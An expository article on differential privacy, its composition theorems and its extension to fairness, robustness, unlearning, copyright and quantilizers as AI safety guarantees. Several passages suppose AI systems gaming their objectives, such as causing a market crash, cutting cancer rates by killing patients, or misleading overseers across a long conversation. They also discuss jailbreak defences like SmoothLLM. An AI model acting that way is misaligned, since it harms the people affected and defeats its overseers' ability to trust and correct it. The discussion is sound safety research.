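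Smith's proof uses the fact that, for any fixed pair of neighbouring datasets, the output of any algorithm with parameter ε and δ = 0 can be generated by post-processing one randomised response. This is a toss of a biased coin that correctly reports which dataset was used with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). So k algorithms reveal no more than k such tosses. At ε = 0.1, the coin is right 52.5% of the time. The privacy loss is +0.1 when it is right and −0.1 when it is wrong, so the loss averages only 0.005 per toss.

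After 100 tosses, the average total loss is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. The worst case of 10 requires all 100 tosses to point the right way, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸. A standard bound on sums of independent variables says that the total exceeds its average by more than tε√k with probability at most e^(−t²/2). Setting that probability equal to a small allowance δ′ gives t = √(2 ln(1/δ′)). The usual statement of the theorem, which Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010, uses a slightly generous figure for the average:

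ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

The total δ is kδ + δ′.

For 100 queries at ε = 0.1, with δ′ = 10⁻⁵:

- Basic composition gives 100 × 0.1 = 10.
- The first term of the advanced bound is 0.1 × √(200 × 11.51) ≈ 4.80.
- The second term is 10 × (e^0.1 − 1) ≈ 1.05, so the advanced total is about 5.9.

The bound on how much probabilities can change falls from a factor of about 22,000 to about 350, which is still a weak guarantee for any one person. A data holder who wants a total ε of 1 for the same 100 queries can use ε = 0.01 for each under the basic rule and about 0.02 under the advanced one, which halves the noise. The reduction grows with the number of queries. For 10,000 queries and the same total, the advanced rule needs only about a twentieth of the noise.

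The basic rule gives a smaller bound when there are few queries (up to 28 at these settings), and data holders can use whichever bound is smaller. In the form above, the advanced rule never helps if each ε exceeds about 0.69, because its second term alone is then larger than kε, the basic rule's bound.

The improvement over the basic rule depends on allowing a small δ. Steinke shows that with δ = 0 the basic rule is exact for noisy counts, because every noise draw could land on the same side. A guarantee without exceptions has to cover that case, even though its probability is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for 100 draws.

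*Concentrated differential privacy*, a variant that limits the whole distribution of the loss through a number ρ, allows tighter accounting. The ρ values of separate releases add up, and an algorithm with parameter ε has a ρ of at most ε²/2, so the 100 queries have a total ρ of at most 0.5. Steinke's conversion, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), turns this into a total ε of about 5.3. The Census Bureau used this variant for the 2020 census. Dwork notes that computing the best possible total is intractable in general when the releases have different parameters, so practitioners work with bounds.

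### What the arithmetic needs

Each answer needs fresh noise, because the proofs multiply probabilities, which requires the noise to be independent. Suppose the insurer reuses one random number, say 2.3, for both days' counts. Each count is still differentially private by itself, but anyone who subtracts one from the other gets the exact change, and the new employee has no protection. The noise must also stay secret, so it has to be drawn by someone Alice trusts, either the data holder or, in a coin-toss survey, Alice herself. The guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses every question, provided he can't influence the noise.

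The standard composition theorems let an analyst choose each question after seeing earlier answers, but they require the number of questions and their ε values to be fixed in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) relaxed this requirement. A filter halts the analysis before it exceeds a preset budget, while an odometer keeps a running bound on the loss so far. Odometers give slightly weaker bounds because an analyst can stop when the loss happens to be high. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) built filters that essentially match the bounds of advanced composition. A data holder can therefore keep a running record instead of fixing the list in advance, but each release must still have a known ε and be recorded, because a single unrecorded release of raw data makes the total meaningless.

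**Every use is measured by the same quantity, ε.** For both a medical average and a traffic count, ε measures how much the release can reveal about whether Alice's record is in the data. The ε values of different releases can be added directly only if the releases protect the same unit. If one release protects a person and another protects a single day of that person's phone use, the daily guarantee first has to be converted by group privacy, which multiplies its ε by 30 for a month of use.

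Under these conditions, designers can build complicated private systems from simple parts, which Dwork considers the key to the definition's success. No comparable common measure exists yet for adding up the safety of an AI system's separate actions.

### Does good composition force this definition?

Differential privacy protects Alice even from an attacker who knows every other record, a stronger guarantee than most people would think to ask for. Several researchers have proposed weaker definitions that protect only typical datasets. In *Differential privacy from axioms*, Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025) proved that no materially different definition can compose well for statistical tasks, where the data are independent draws from a population and the aim is to learn about that population.

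The argument starts with an arbitrary privacy measure, which gives each algorithm a score of zero or more. Lower scores mean more privacy, and an algorithm counts as private if it scores at most 1. The measure must satisfy four axioms. For each axiom, the last column of the table shows what could count as private under some measure that only had to satisfy the other three.

| Axiom | Requirement | What could pass without it |
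|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Reordering the records, or relabelling the values in them, never makes an algorithm less private | Publishing the first half of the records; or publishing all of them whenever one value fills 60% of the data |
| No blatant non-privacy | No private algorithm lets an attacker recover 90% of the records on average, when he could not have guessed even one without it | Any algorithm |
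| Strong composition | Running ℓ algorithms that each score v gives a score of about v·ℓ^c, for some c below 1 | Publishing half the records |
| Linear scalability | With k times as much data, some algorithm does the same job with a score of about 1/k | Publishing half the records |

By the theorem, if a measure satisfies all four axioms, any algorithm that is private under that measure has a differentially private counterpart. The counterpart solves the same statistical tasks, with a failure probability higher by at most a constant factor, and the number of records it needs is polynomial in n, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Differential privacy itself satisfies the axioms once ε and δ are combined into a single score.

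The proof depends on stability. An algorithm is unstable if its outputs on two independent samples from the same population tend to differ noticeably. Blanc and colleagues take an unstable algorithm that reads m records, relabel the data at random and run it. The output reveals roughly one bit about which dataset it came from. They repeat this with new random labels, and about m log m runs are enough to reconstruct nearly the whole dataset, much as Dinur and Nissim's attacker did with approximate counts.

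The combined runs are blatantly non-private, so they score above 1. Strong composition then implies that at least one run scores at least about m^(−c), and the preprocessing axiom implies that the original algorithm does too. Any algorithm that scores lower is therefore stable, and an earlier result by Mark Bun and colleagues converts stable algorithms into differentially private ones.

The low score comes from linear scalability. An algorithm that is private with n records has a version with m records that scores about n/m. This score is below m^(−c) once m^(1−c) exceeds n. For c = 1/2, the best rate known, that takes about n² records, but if c were 1, no amount of data would be enough.

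That is why it isn't enough for losses to add up. Consider a measure that gives an algorithm a score of 2j/n if it reads only j of the n records. The scores add under composition, but an algorithm that publishes half the records scores 1 and passes. Taking the square root of every score makes the measure appear to compose better, and the scalability axiom is meant to rule this out.

### Could the same demand single out a definition elsewhere?

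In cryptography, *General Composition and Universal Composability in Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2003) proved that staying secure on a network alongside arbitrary other protocols is equivalent to meeting a slightly relaxed form of universal composability, a definition that some might have thought too strict. In both cryptography and differential privacy, the requirement that a guarantee hold under composition determines most of the definition.

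This is encouraging for anyone looking for a definition of safe AI behaviour, but three limits on the result weaken the inference. First, the equivalence is loose. The conversion goes from n records to n², so a study of 1,000 people becomes one of a million, and it may take an impractical amount of computing time. Second, the theorem covers only statistical tasks, so it doesn't settle what to do when a census has to describe the particular people it counted. Third, the axioms exclude the strict version of differential privacy, with δ = 0, because it lacks strong composition. Blanc and colleagues leave open which axioms would single it out.

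The theorem also came nearly twenty years after the definition, and the researchers who proved it chose their axioms knowing what they hoped to derive. The theorem is good evidence that differential privacy was not an arbitrary choice, but much weaker evidence that someone without a definition could have found one by starting from axioms.

The result also depends on axioms other than composition. Only the ban on blatant non-privacy is specific to privacy, and Blanc and colleagues point out that their axioms would suit any measure of an algorithm's stability. Another field would need its own failure that everyone recognises, and a proof that many uses of a bad system add up to that failure. It would probably also need an equivalent of sample size. More data reduces each person's influence on the output, but there is no obvious resource that makes an AI system k times less likely to deceive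 its overseers when developers supply k times as much of it.

Composition achieves little without an agreed definition of failure. For example, Nayebi's truthfulness rule composes perfectly, since a thousand true sentences are still true when put together, but it still permits selective reporting.

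## What happened when the same method was applied to fairness, copyright, data deletion and robustness?

Researchers have tried applying differential privacy's method to other fields. Each time, they kept the limit on how much an output's probability can differ between two cases, but changed which two cases they compared. The results range from a clear success to a definition that allowed what it was meant to prevent.

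### Fairness

Suppose a bank promises to approve the same share of loan applications from two ethnic groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) argues that this promise protects individuals poorly. A bank that dislikes one group could keep the promise by approving that group's least reliable applicants and rejecting its best ones, then later point to the defaults as evidence against the group.

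They require instead that similar people receive similar treatment. A classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and d(x, y) is a number for how much persons x and y differ for the task at hand. M is fair if, for every pair of people and every outcome a,

Pr[M(x) = a] ≤ e^(d(x, y)) · Pr[M(y) = a]

This definition is differential privacy with people in place of datasets. The two definitions are the same if x and y are datasets and d is ε times the number of records in which they differ.

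Suppose Alice and Beth are at distance 0.1 and the bank approves Beth with probability 60%. The limit on approvals puts Alice's chance between 54% and 66%, and the limit on refusals narrows the range to 56–64%. The bank can't be certain to approve one and refuse the other, so it has to decide some cases by lottery.

The mathematics carries over well. Post-processing cannot make a fair classifier unfair, and a linear program finds the fair classifier that costs the bank least. Dwork and colleagues also prove that fairness to individuals produces equal approval rates for two groups exactly when members of one group can be paired with members of the other so that the average distance within pairs is small.

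All of this depends on the measure d, which the theory doesn't supply. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the assumption that d is available is one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose a measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and note that lenders already use credit scores in this way. But if past discrimination has lowered one group's scores, a measure based on those scores will place people in that group far from equally reliable people in the other group. The classifier can then treat them very differently and still meet the definition.

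Experts could judge a sample of pairs, but a million people form about 500 billion pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no method based on sampling can guarantee the condition for all of them, and it uses a weaker condition instead. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) still listed the need for policy-makers to define the measure as a difficulty. The definition has been influential, but a lender who wants to use it today still needs someone to define the measure, as in 2011.

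### Robustness to small changes in an image

Image classifiers have a similar problem, though the distance between images is easier to measure. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. In a well-known example, a small sticker on a stop sign makes a self-driving car read it as a yield sign. New attacks broke most early defences soon after they were published, much as happened with k-anonymity and its successors.

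*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Its system, PixelDP, adds noise in an early layer of a neural network, so the scores for each label are differentially private with respect to small changes in the image. The later layers only post-process the noisy output, so the method works with almost any network. PixelDP runs the network many times with fresh noise and averages the scores.

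Differential privacy limits how far these averages can move. If the image changes by no more than the amount the noise was designed for, the leading label's average score falls at most to (score − δ)/e^ε, and any rival's rises at most to e^ε · score + δ. The label therefore cannot change if

leading score > e^(2ε) · (best rival's score) + (1 + e^ε)δ

The experiments used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. At those settings, any label with an average score above about 0.90 is safe, because the other labels' scores add up to less than about 0.10.

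The experiments measured the size of a change to an image as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the undefended network was right 77.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 68.3% with noise designed for changes of size 0.1, and to 37.7% with noise designed for changes of size 1. At the smaller noise level, the network's label was correct for 59% of the test images and could not be altered by any change smaller than 0.09.

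Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a much better bound for a simpler method. Their classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, labels many such noisy copies of the image, and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of that label under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than R can alter the result, where

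R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The proof is easiest with two labels, where R equals σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Changing the image by an amount s shifts the distribution of noisy copies by s. In the worst case, the classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, and its probability of giving the original label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ). This stays above one half as long as s is less than R.

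With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. To switch the label, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over 1,000 pixel values would have to alter each by more than 5 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Nobody can prove a larger R from p_A and p_B alone, because for any bigger change, some classifier with the same probabilities would switch its label.

The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show how much accuracy the guarantee costs:

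| Radius R | Images with a correct label that no smaller change can alter | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

They dropped the name PixelDP because their proof no longer used differential privacy. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) returned to differential privacy and derived the same radius from a newer form of it. It then used composition to cover defences with several steps, where each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Two steps with σ = 0.71 each give the same radius as one step with σ = 0.5, so adapting to the image does not reduce the guaranteed radius.

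Computing time has been a serious obstacle. Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies of each image. At that rate, ImageNet's 50,000 test images would take more than 1,500 hours of GPU time, according to *RRISE* (2026). *RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the results. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula and reports higher certified accuracy at nearly ten times the speed.

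Other researchers avoid noise by building networks with a known Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output never moves more than L times as far as the input. A single run of the network then gives a certificate. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to networks with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy at radius 1 on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such work, notes that every standard layer has a Lipschitz constant except attention layers, which today's language models largely consist of.

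Text raises a further problem. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for discrete text, and removes random parts of the prompt instead. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence against prompts that get round a model's safeguards, changes random characters in the prompt and combines the model's answers. Its proof assumes that an attack always fails once some number k of its characters have changed.

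*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds. In tests with two known kinds of attack, the attacks' success rate fell exponentially as more characters were changed, but not to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that attacks fail with a certain probability, which it estimates from the tests. This assumption is more accurate, but it makes the guarantee depend on future attacks resembling past ones. Certificates were supposed to remove that dependence.

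The mathematics succeeded for robustness, within a narrow definition. The certificate guarantees that small changes to an image won't alter its label, but not that the label is correct. Lecuyer and colleagues also acknowledge that some attacks don't fit any limit on the size of pixel changes. Slightly rotating a stop sign, for example, changes many pixels by a lot, though a driver would still recognise it. The pixel measure is easy to write down, unlike the measure that fairness needs, but it only roughly captures whether two images look the same to a person.

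### Data deletion

The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased. If a company has trained a model on Alice's data, deleting her record from the database doesn't remove its influence on the model. The company could retrain the model from scratch without her data, but doing so for every request is expensive.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined a cheaper alternative. Let A be the training algorithm, D the data and x the record to remove. A removal procedure M gives ε-certified removal if, for every set T of possible models,

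e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] / Pr[A(D without x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε

The top line describes a model after the company has removed Alice's data, and the bottom line describes a model that never had her data. If the two are nearly indistinguishable, nobody can tell from the first model whether it was ever trained on her data. A differentially private training algorithm meets this definition without removing anything, because its models barely depend on her record. But certified removal is easier to achieve than differential privacy. For example, a classifier that stores its training examples and compares each new case with the nearest one is not differentially private, but the company can remove Alice perfectly by deleting her entry.

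A model's weights can be very close to those of a model retrained without someone's data and still reveal that the person was in the original data. Suppose Alice is the only person in the data with a certain rare feature. A model trained without her gives that feature a weight of exactly zero, so any nonzero weight, however small, reveals that her data was used.

Guo and colleagues solve this for linear models. Training finds the lowest point of a loss function, which measures the model's errors. Removing Alice's data moves that point a little, and they estimate its new position with a single calculation from the function's slope and curvature. The estimate is slightly off, and the direction of the error could reveal that her data had been used. So they add a random tilt to the loss function during training, large enough to hide the error. The tilt's scale is the largest possible error divided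 by ε, as the scale of Laplace noise for a count is sensitivity divided by ε.

For logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, the error after one removal is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of records and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With a million records and λ = 0.01, this limit is about 0.01. The limit grows in proportion to the number of removals, so after enough requests the company has to retrain. The proof requires a loss function with a single lowest point, which deep neural networks don't have.

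Later researchers kept the form of the definition. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) uses a version with both ε and δ. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) lets the inequality fail for a small share of possible datasets. This makes the guarantee easier to prove for models with many parameters, but it gives no protection to people in an unusual dataset.

A different problem arises if Alice doesn't trust the company. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different data can produce the same model. Neural networks learn in many small steps, each based on the average effect of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. A company could therefore find a substitute for every batch that contained Alice's photo, one that produces the same step without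 it, and claim that the unchanged model never used her photo. Thudi and colleagues did this with standard models and datasets.

They conclude that deletion has to be a claim about the procedure that produced the final weights, with outside checks that the company followed it. Nobody can establish deletion by examining the weights themselves. They compare this with the step that led to differential privacy, which was to judge the algorithm rather than the table it publishes. Guo and colleagues' inequality has the right form because it compares the probabilities of two procedures' outputs, but nobody can check it from one finished model.

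### Copyright

Generative models sometimes reproduce works they were trained on. To prove infringement in the United States, the owner of a work has to show that the other party had access to it and produced something substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, based a definition on the access requirement.

For each protected work C, let safe_C be a model trained without it. A model p is k-near access-free, or k-NAF, if for every protected work C, every prompt x and every output y,

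p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x)

p is therefore at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce something similar to C. Since a model that has never seen a particular novel is extremely unlikely to write it, a small k seems to be enough.

The comparison resembles Alice's choice to stay out of a dataset, but differs in two ways. The limit applies in only one direction, because copying less than the safe model raises no copyright problem. It also applies only to the model's outputs, so the model could store its entire training set as long as it never output any of it.

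Vyas and colleagues also found a simple way to build such a model. They split the data in half, so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train models q₁ and q₂ on the two halves. The final model gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled to add up to one:

p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the smaller probabilities. Since p is at most q₁/Z and at most q₂/Z, and one of these models never saw C, k is at most log₂(1/Z(x)) for that prompt. The more the two models agree, the closer Z is to 1 and the stronger the guarantee.

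For example, suppose each model prints a memorised poem from its own half of the data 50% of the time, and otherwise the two behave identically. Each model gives the other's poem a probability of zero, so the combined model prints neither poem. Z is 1/2, and k is 1.

The experiments were encouraging. The researchers added many copies of two pictures to a set of small images and trained an image generator that often reproduced them. A variant of the method rejected 3.5% of the generator's outputs, and none of the 2,000 images it accepted copied either picture. The proven k was about 500, which still keeps the chance of producing one particular image negligible. That chance can be at most 2^500 times what it would be under a safe model, which the researchers estimated at around 2^(−7680). With language models, the combined model predicted text slightly better than either of the two models it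 was built from.

### How a model can meet the copyright definition and still copy

In 2025 Aloni Cohen proved that this definition does not prevent verbatim copying. The current version of his paper, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen 2026), gives two constructions.

The first, based on an observation by Thomas Steinke, breaks the split-data method. Copyright protects the expression in a work but not its ideas, so a user can describe a book's ideas without using anything protected. Suppose the training algorithm also builds a lookup table that returns a work whenever a prompt states that work's ideas. If a book is in the first half of the data, q₁ always answers the matching prompt with its full text. The other model has no entry for the book and gives every possible text, including the book, a tiny probability. The smaller of the two probabilities is therefore zero for everything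 except the book. Rescaling raises the book's probability to 1, so the combined model prints it with certainty.

This is consistent with the theorem because the two models almost completely disagree on this prompt, so Z is tiny and the bound on k is huge. But the user has done nothing wrong and has no warning of this.

Cohen's other construction shows that a model can keep k small on every prompt and still reveal its whole training set over many prompts. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss, so its answers contain nothing from any book. With k = 0.1, another model may give heads up to 2^0.1 × 50%, or 53.6%, of the time. It could favour heads when a certain bit of a book is 1 and tails when it is 0. After repeating the prompt 10,000 times, a user can tell with almost no doubt which side is favoured, and therefore what the bit is. She can then do the same for each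 remaining bit of the training set.

Differential privacy doesn't have this weakness if it protects the trained model, because the model's answers are then all post-processing, however many prompts a user sends. Near access-freeness limits each answer separately, and Cohen's proof shows that those limits don't combine into a useful limit on all the answers together.

Cohen calls a training algorithm *tainted* if some fixed user who knows only a work's ideas can copy from the training data, no matter what the data are. He argues that any meaningful definition of copyright protection must rule out tainted algorithms. This condition plays the same role for copyright that Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack played for privacy.

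No developer would deliberately build Cohen's lookup table, and he accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many ordinary settings. There is also some evidence that it is weak in practice. In 2024 Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi reliably got an image generator to produce infringing images by prompting it repeatedly, although the protection they attacked differed somewhat from the original. Cohen's proof doesn't show that every system meeting the definition fails, but the definition can't serve as a guarantee because it permits the worst possible case.

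### The clean room

Cohen's replacement borrows a practice from the computer industry. A company that wants to make a compatible product gives a "clean room" team the specifications but not the original product, so that any resemblance must come from independent work.

He imagines a user working with a model whose training data contained nothing derived from a protected work c. She is β-blameless if, for every such c, the probability that she produces something substantially similar to c, or to any other protected work the data gave no access to, is at most β. A training algorithm is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies with probability at most κ when using the real model. The guarantee does not protect users who set out to copy, and it does not limit how many prompts careful users can send.

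Differential privacy then returns as a way to meet the definition. Cohen calls a dataset "golden" if at most one item in it derives from any one protected work. Removing everything derived from c then removes at most one item, so the real data and the clean-room data are neighbours. If the training is differentially private, a user's chance of copying c is at most e^ε · β + δ. Adding this up over all N protected works in the data gives

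κ = (e^ε · N + 1)β + Nδ

With ε = 5, δ = 0 and 200,000 works, β has to be about 30 million times smaller than κ. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying (κ = 0.1), which requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A novelist who wants a risk of one in a billion needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (The paper's own values of β for this example, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, are larger than its formula implies.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, so the guarantee might barely cover the toast but not the novel.

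He acknowledges other limits. A golden dataset with tens of thousands of items seems feasible but expensive, and he calls one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch "hopeless". Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. The new definition closes the gaps in the old one, but it is mainly of theoretical interest for now.

In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2024), Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues object to the whole approach. Both differential privacy and near access-freeness limit a work's influence on a model's output. Copyright law often encourages that influence by letting anyone use works whose protection has expired, take ideas and facts from protected ones, or write a parody. The rap group 2 Live Crew borrowed heavily from the song "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the Supreme Court treated their parody as fair use. A model trained without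 the song would be very unlikely to write that parody, so a near access-free model would rarely write it either.

The definitions can also be too lenient. Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the singer Prince from one photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits could infringe Goldsmith's copyright even if her photograph were left out of the training data. The same problem arose for privacy when Bob told Charlie about Alice's divorce.

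Cohen agrees that copyright as a whole can't be reduced to a formula, and says he seeks only conditions that are enough to prevent infringement. These can be stricter than the law but not more lenient, which is why he requires golden data. That seems a fair answer to the Warhol example, but it doesn't help with the parody, and a developer who adopted his conditions would give up some uses that the law permits.

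### Checking findings against the same data

The clearest success was in statistics, where analysts often choose their next question after seeing earlier answers from the same data. This can produce findings that are true of the sample but not of the population it came from.

Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each of 1,000 patients has a disease, and an analyst has 500 facts about each patient that are unrelated to the disease. She checks how well each fact predicts the disease. By chance, most are right slightly more or slightly less than half the time, and she reverses the predictions of those that are right less than half the time. She then predicts the disease by a majority vote of all 500. Her rule is right about 71% of the time on the same patients, but 50% of the time on new ones.

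The usual protection is a holdout, part of the data the analyst sets aside for a final test. But if she tests many ideas on it and adjusts them based on the results, she gradually fits her rule to the holdout too.

Differential privacy prevents this because a rule that fits only the sample must depend heavily on who is in it. If one patient's record is replaced with that of a new patient from the same population, a differentially private analysis is almost equally likely to produce the same rule. The rule's expected accuracy on the original patients is therefore at most e^ε times its expected accuracy on new ones. With ε = 0.1, the analyst's rule would be right about her own patients at most about 55% of the time on average, which is much closer to its accuracy on new patients than 71% is.

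*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) developed this idea and proved stronger results, which hold with high probability and not just on average. The approach depends on composition and post-processing. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) turned it into a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The analyst can do anything with her main data but can only consult the holdout through an algorithm, which compares her result on the main data with the result on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, the algorithm confirms her figure. Otherwise, it gives her the holdout's figure with added noise. An experiment with artificial data showed that reusing an ordinary holdout can mislead the analyst and that Thresholdout protects against this.

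The guarantee gives the analyst what she wanted, a finding that is likely to hold for new patients. It doesn't show that the data are sound or that a correlation is causal. Privacy also isn't the only way to get such a guarantee, since the 2015 paper gets similar results for analyses whose outputs have a short description.

### What separated the successes from the failures

The method worked best where the harm was a kind of dependence on one record. A false discovery depends too much on the people who happen to be in the sample, and a failed deletion leaves a model that still depends on someone who asked for their data to be removed. Limiting that dependence solves both problems directly. No value of k can do the same for copyright, because a lawful parody depends heavily on a protected work, and a model can infringe the copyright in a photograph that was not in its training data.

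The method also needs a comparison that people can specify. Differential privacy uses a dataset without one record, and data deletion uses a model retrained without it, both of which are easy to describe. Fairness needed a measure of similarity between people, which no one had and the theorems could not provide. Robustness had a convenient measure in pixel distance, which allowed rapid progress on a problem somewhat different from the original one.

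Near access-freeness also had an avoidable flaw. It limited each output separately, but harm could build up over many outputs. Cohen fixed this by defining the guarantee over everything a user does with the model, and this guarantee could then be proved using differential privacy.

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest where a definition for AI systems might go wrong. Suppose a developer defined honesty by limiting how far any one message could distort an overseer's beliefs. The developer would need a measure of distortion, which seems at least as hard to agree on as a measure of similarity between loan applicants. Even with a perfect measure, a system could stay within the limit on every message and still completely mislead the overseer over a long conversation.

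## Can safe behaviour be defined by comparison with a trusted baseline?

Differential privacy compares an algorithm's behaviour with and without one person's data. A guarantee for an AI system could instead compare the system with a baseline policy that people already trust, such as the conduct of a careful human in the same job. It would limit how much more likely the system is than the baseline to take any given action.

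### Choosing at random from the best actions

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design with this property. She was worried that a system that looks for the highest-scoring action will exploit whatever its designers left out of the score. MIRI's summary of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

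Taylor called her alternative a quantilizer. It starts from a baseline D, which assigns a probability D(a) to each possible action a, for instance the probability that a human would take it. It ranks the actions by the designers' score and keeps the top-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the baseline's probability. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to its baseline probability. With q = 1, it imitates the baseline. As q shrinks, it comes closer to picking the highest-scoring action that the baseline might take.

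The guarantee takes two lines to prove. The remaining actions have a total baseline probability of q, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to one. Its probability Q(a) for any action is therefore at most D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any measure of harm that is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm and the right side is 1/q times the baseline's. If c is 1 for every action in some set S and 0 for the others, the same line becomes

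Pr[Q ∈ S] ≤ (1/q) · Pr[D ∈ S]

This is the differential privacy inequality with ε = ln(1/q) and δ = 0, but it holds in only one direction. The other direction fails because the quantilizer gives zero probability to most of the actions the baseline might take. The one-sided bound is enough if the aim is only to limit bad actions. Near access-freeness, the copyright definition, is one-sided for a similar reason.

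With q = 0.01, ε is about 4.6 and the factor is 100. If a human trader has a one-in-a-million chance of placing an order that crashes the market, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. The chance is that high only if every such order ranks in the top 1% by profit. The bound would hold even if a saboteur had written the score, just as differential privacy holds against an attacker who knows every other record.

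An easy way to get the same bound is to draw 100 actions from the baseline and take the one with the highest score. The harm from the chosen action can't exceed the total harm from all 100, and the expected total is 100 times the expected harm of a single baseline action. This works well for moderate values of q, but q = 0.000001 would take about a million draws per decision. A commenter in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, still describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

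### A bound that needs no definition of harm

The quantilizer's bound needs no definition of harm, just as differential privacy needs no list of attacks. The bound holds for every non-negative c, including measures that nobody has written down. This avoids much of the difficulty of defining "catastrophic", because people who disagree about which outcomes count can each use their own definition and the same factor of 100 applies.

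MIRI gives the example of a system that is supposed to cure cancer and finds that it can lower cancer rates by making people die of something else. A quantilizer is unlikely to adopt this plan if its baseline would almost never do so, even if the designers didn't foresee the plan. For the same reason, a quantilizer is unlikely to hand its work to a more dangerous system that maximises the score, provided the baseline rarely does such things.

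A quantilizer achieves the highest average score of any method that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the baseline. It does this by giving the best actions first as much probability as that limit allows. A method that exceeds the limit for even one action has a weaker guarantee, since all the harm might come from that action.

### Is a factor of 100 acceptable?

An ε of 4.6 is large by the standards of differential privacy. The table shows the benefit that different values of q would give if the scores of the baseline's actions followed a bell curve.

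| q | ε = ln(1/q) | Expected harm, at most | Average score, in standard deviations above the baseline's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 times the baseline's | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 times | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 times | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,000 times | 3.4 |

At ε = 0.1, the quantilizer drops only the worst tenth of the baseline's actions, so it is hardly more useful than imitating the baseline. To be much more useful, it needs a factor that would look alarming as a risk ratio in a medical study.

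Whether the factor is acceptable depends on how rare the harm is under the baseline. An assistant that made a hundred times as many spelling mistakes would be useless, but a hundredfold increase in a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm may be tolerable. The baseline's rate is hard to know, however. If a regulator wants the chance of catastrophe per decision to be below one in a million, and q = 0.01, the baseline's chance must be below one in 100 million. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million baseline decisions without a catastrophe, by the same reasoning as for the car that drove a million miles.

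The number of decisions matters too, because the bound covers one choice, and factors of 100 can multiply when a system makes many.

Some baselines have more expected harm than they appear to. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) splits what a designer wants into a stated score and an unstated remainder. The baseline comes from human demonstrations, on the theory that a good teacher will demonstrate even what they forget to mention. The quantilizer's guarantee holds if the unstated part can only subtract value, but if that part can also add value without limit, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

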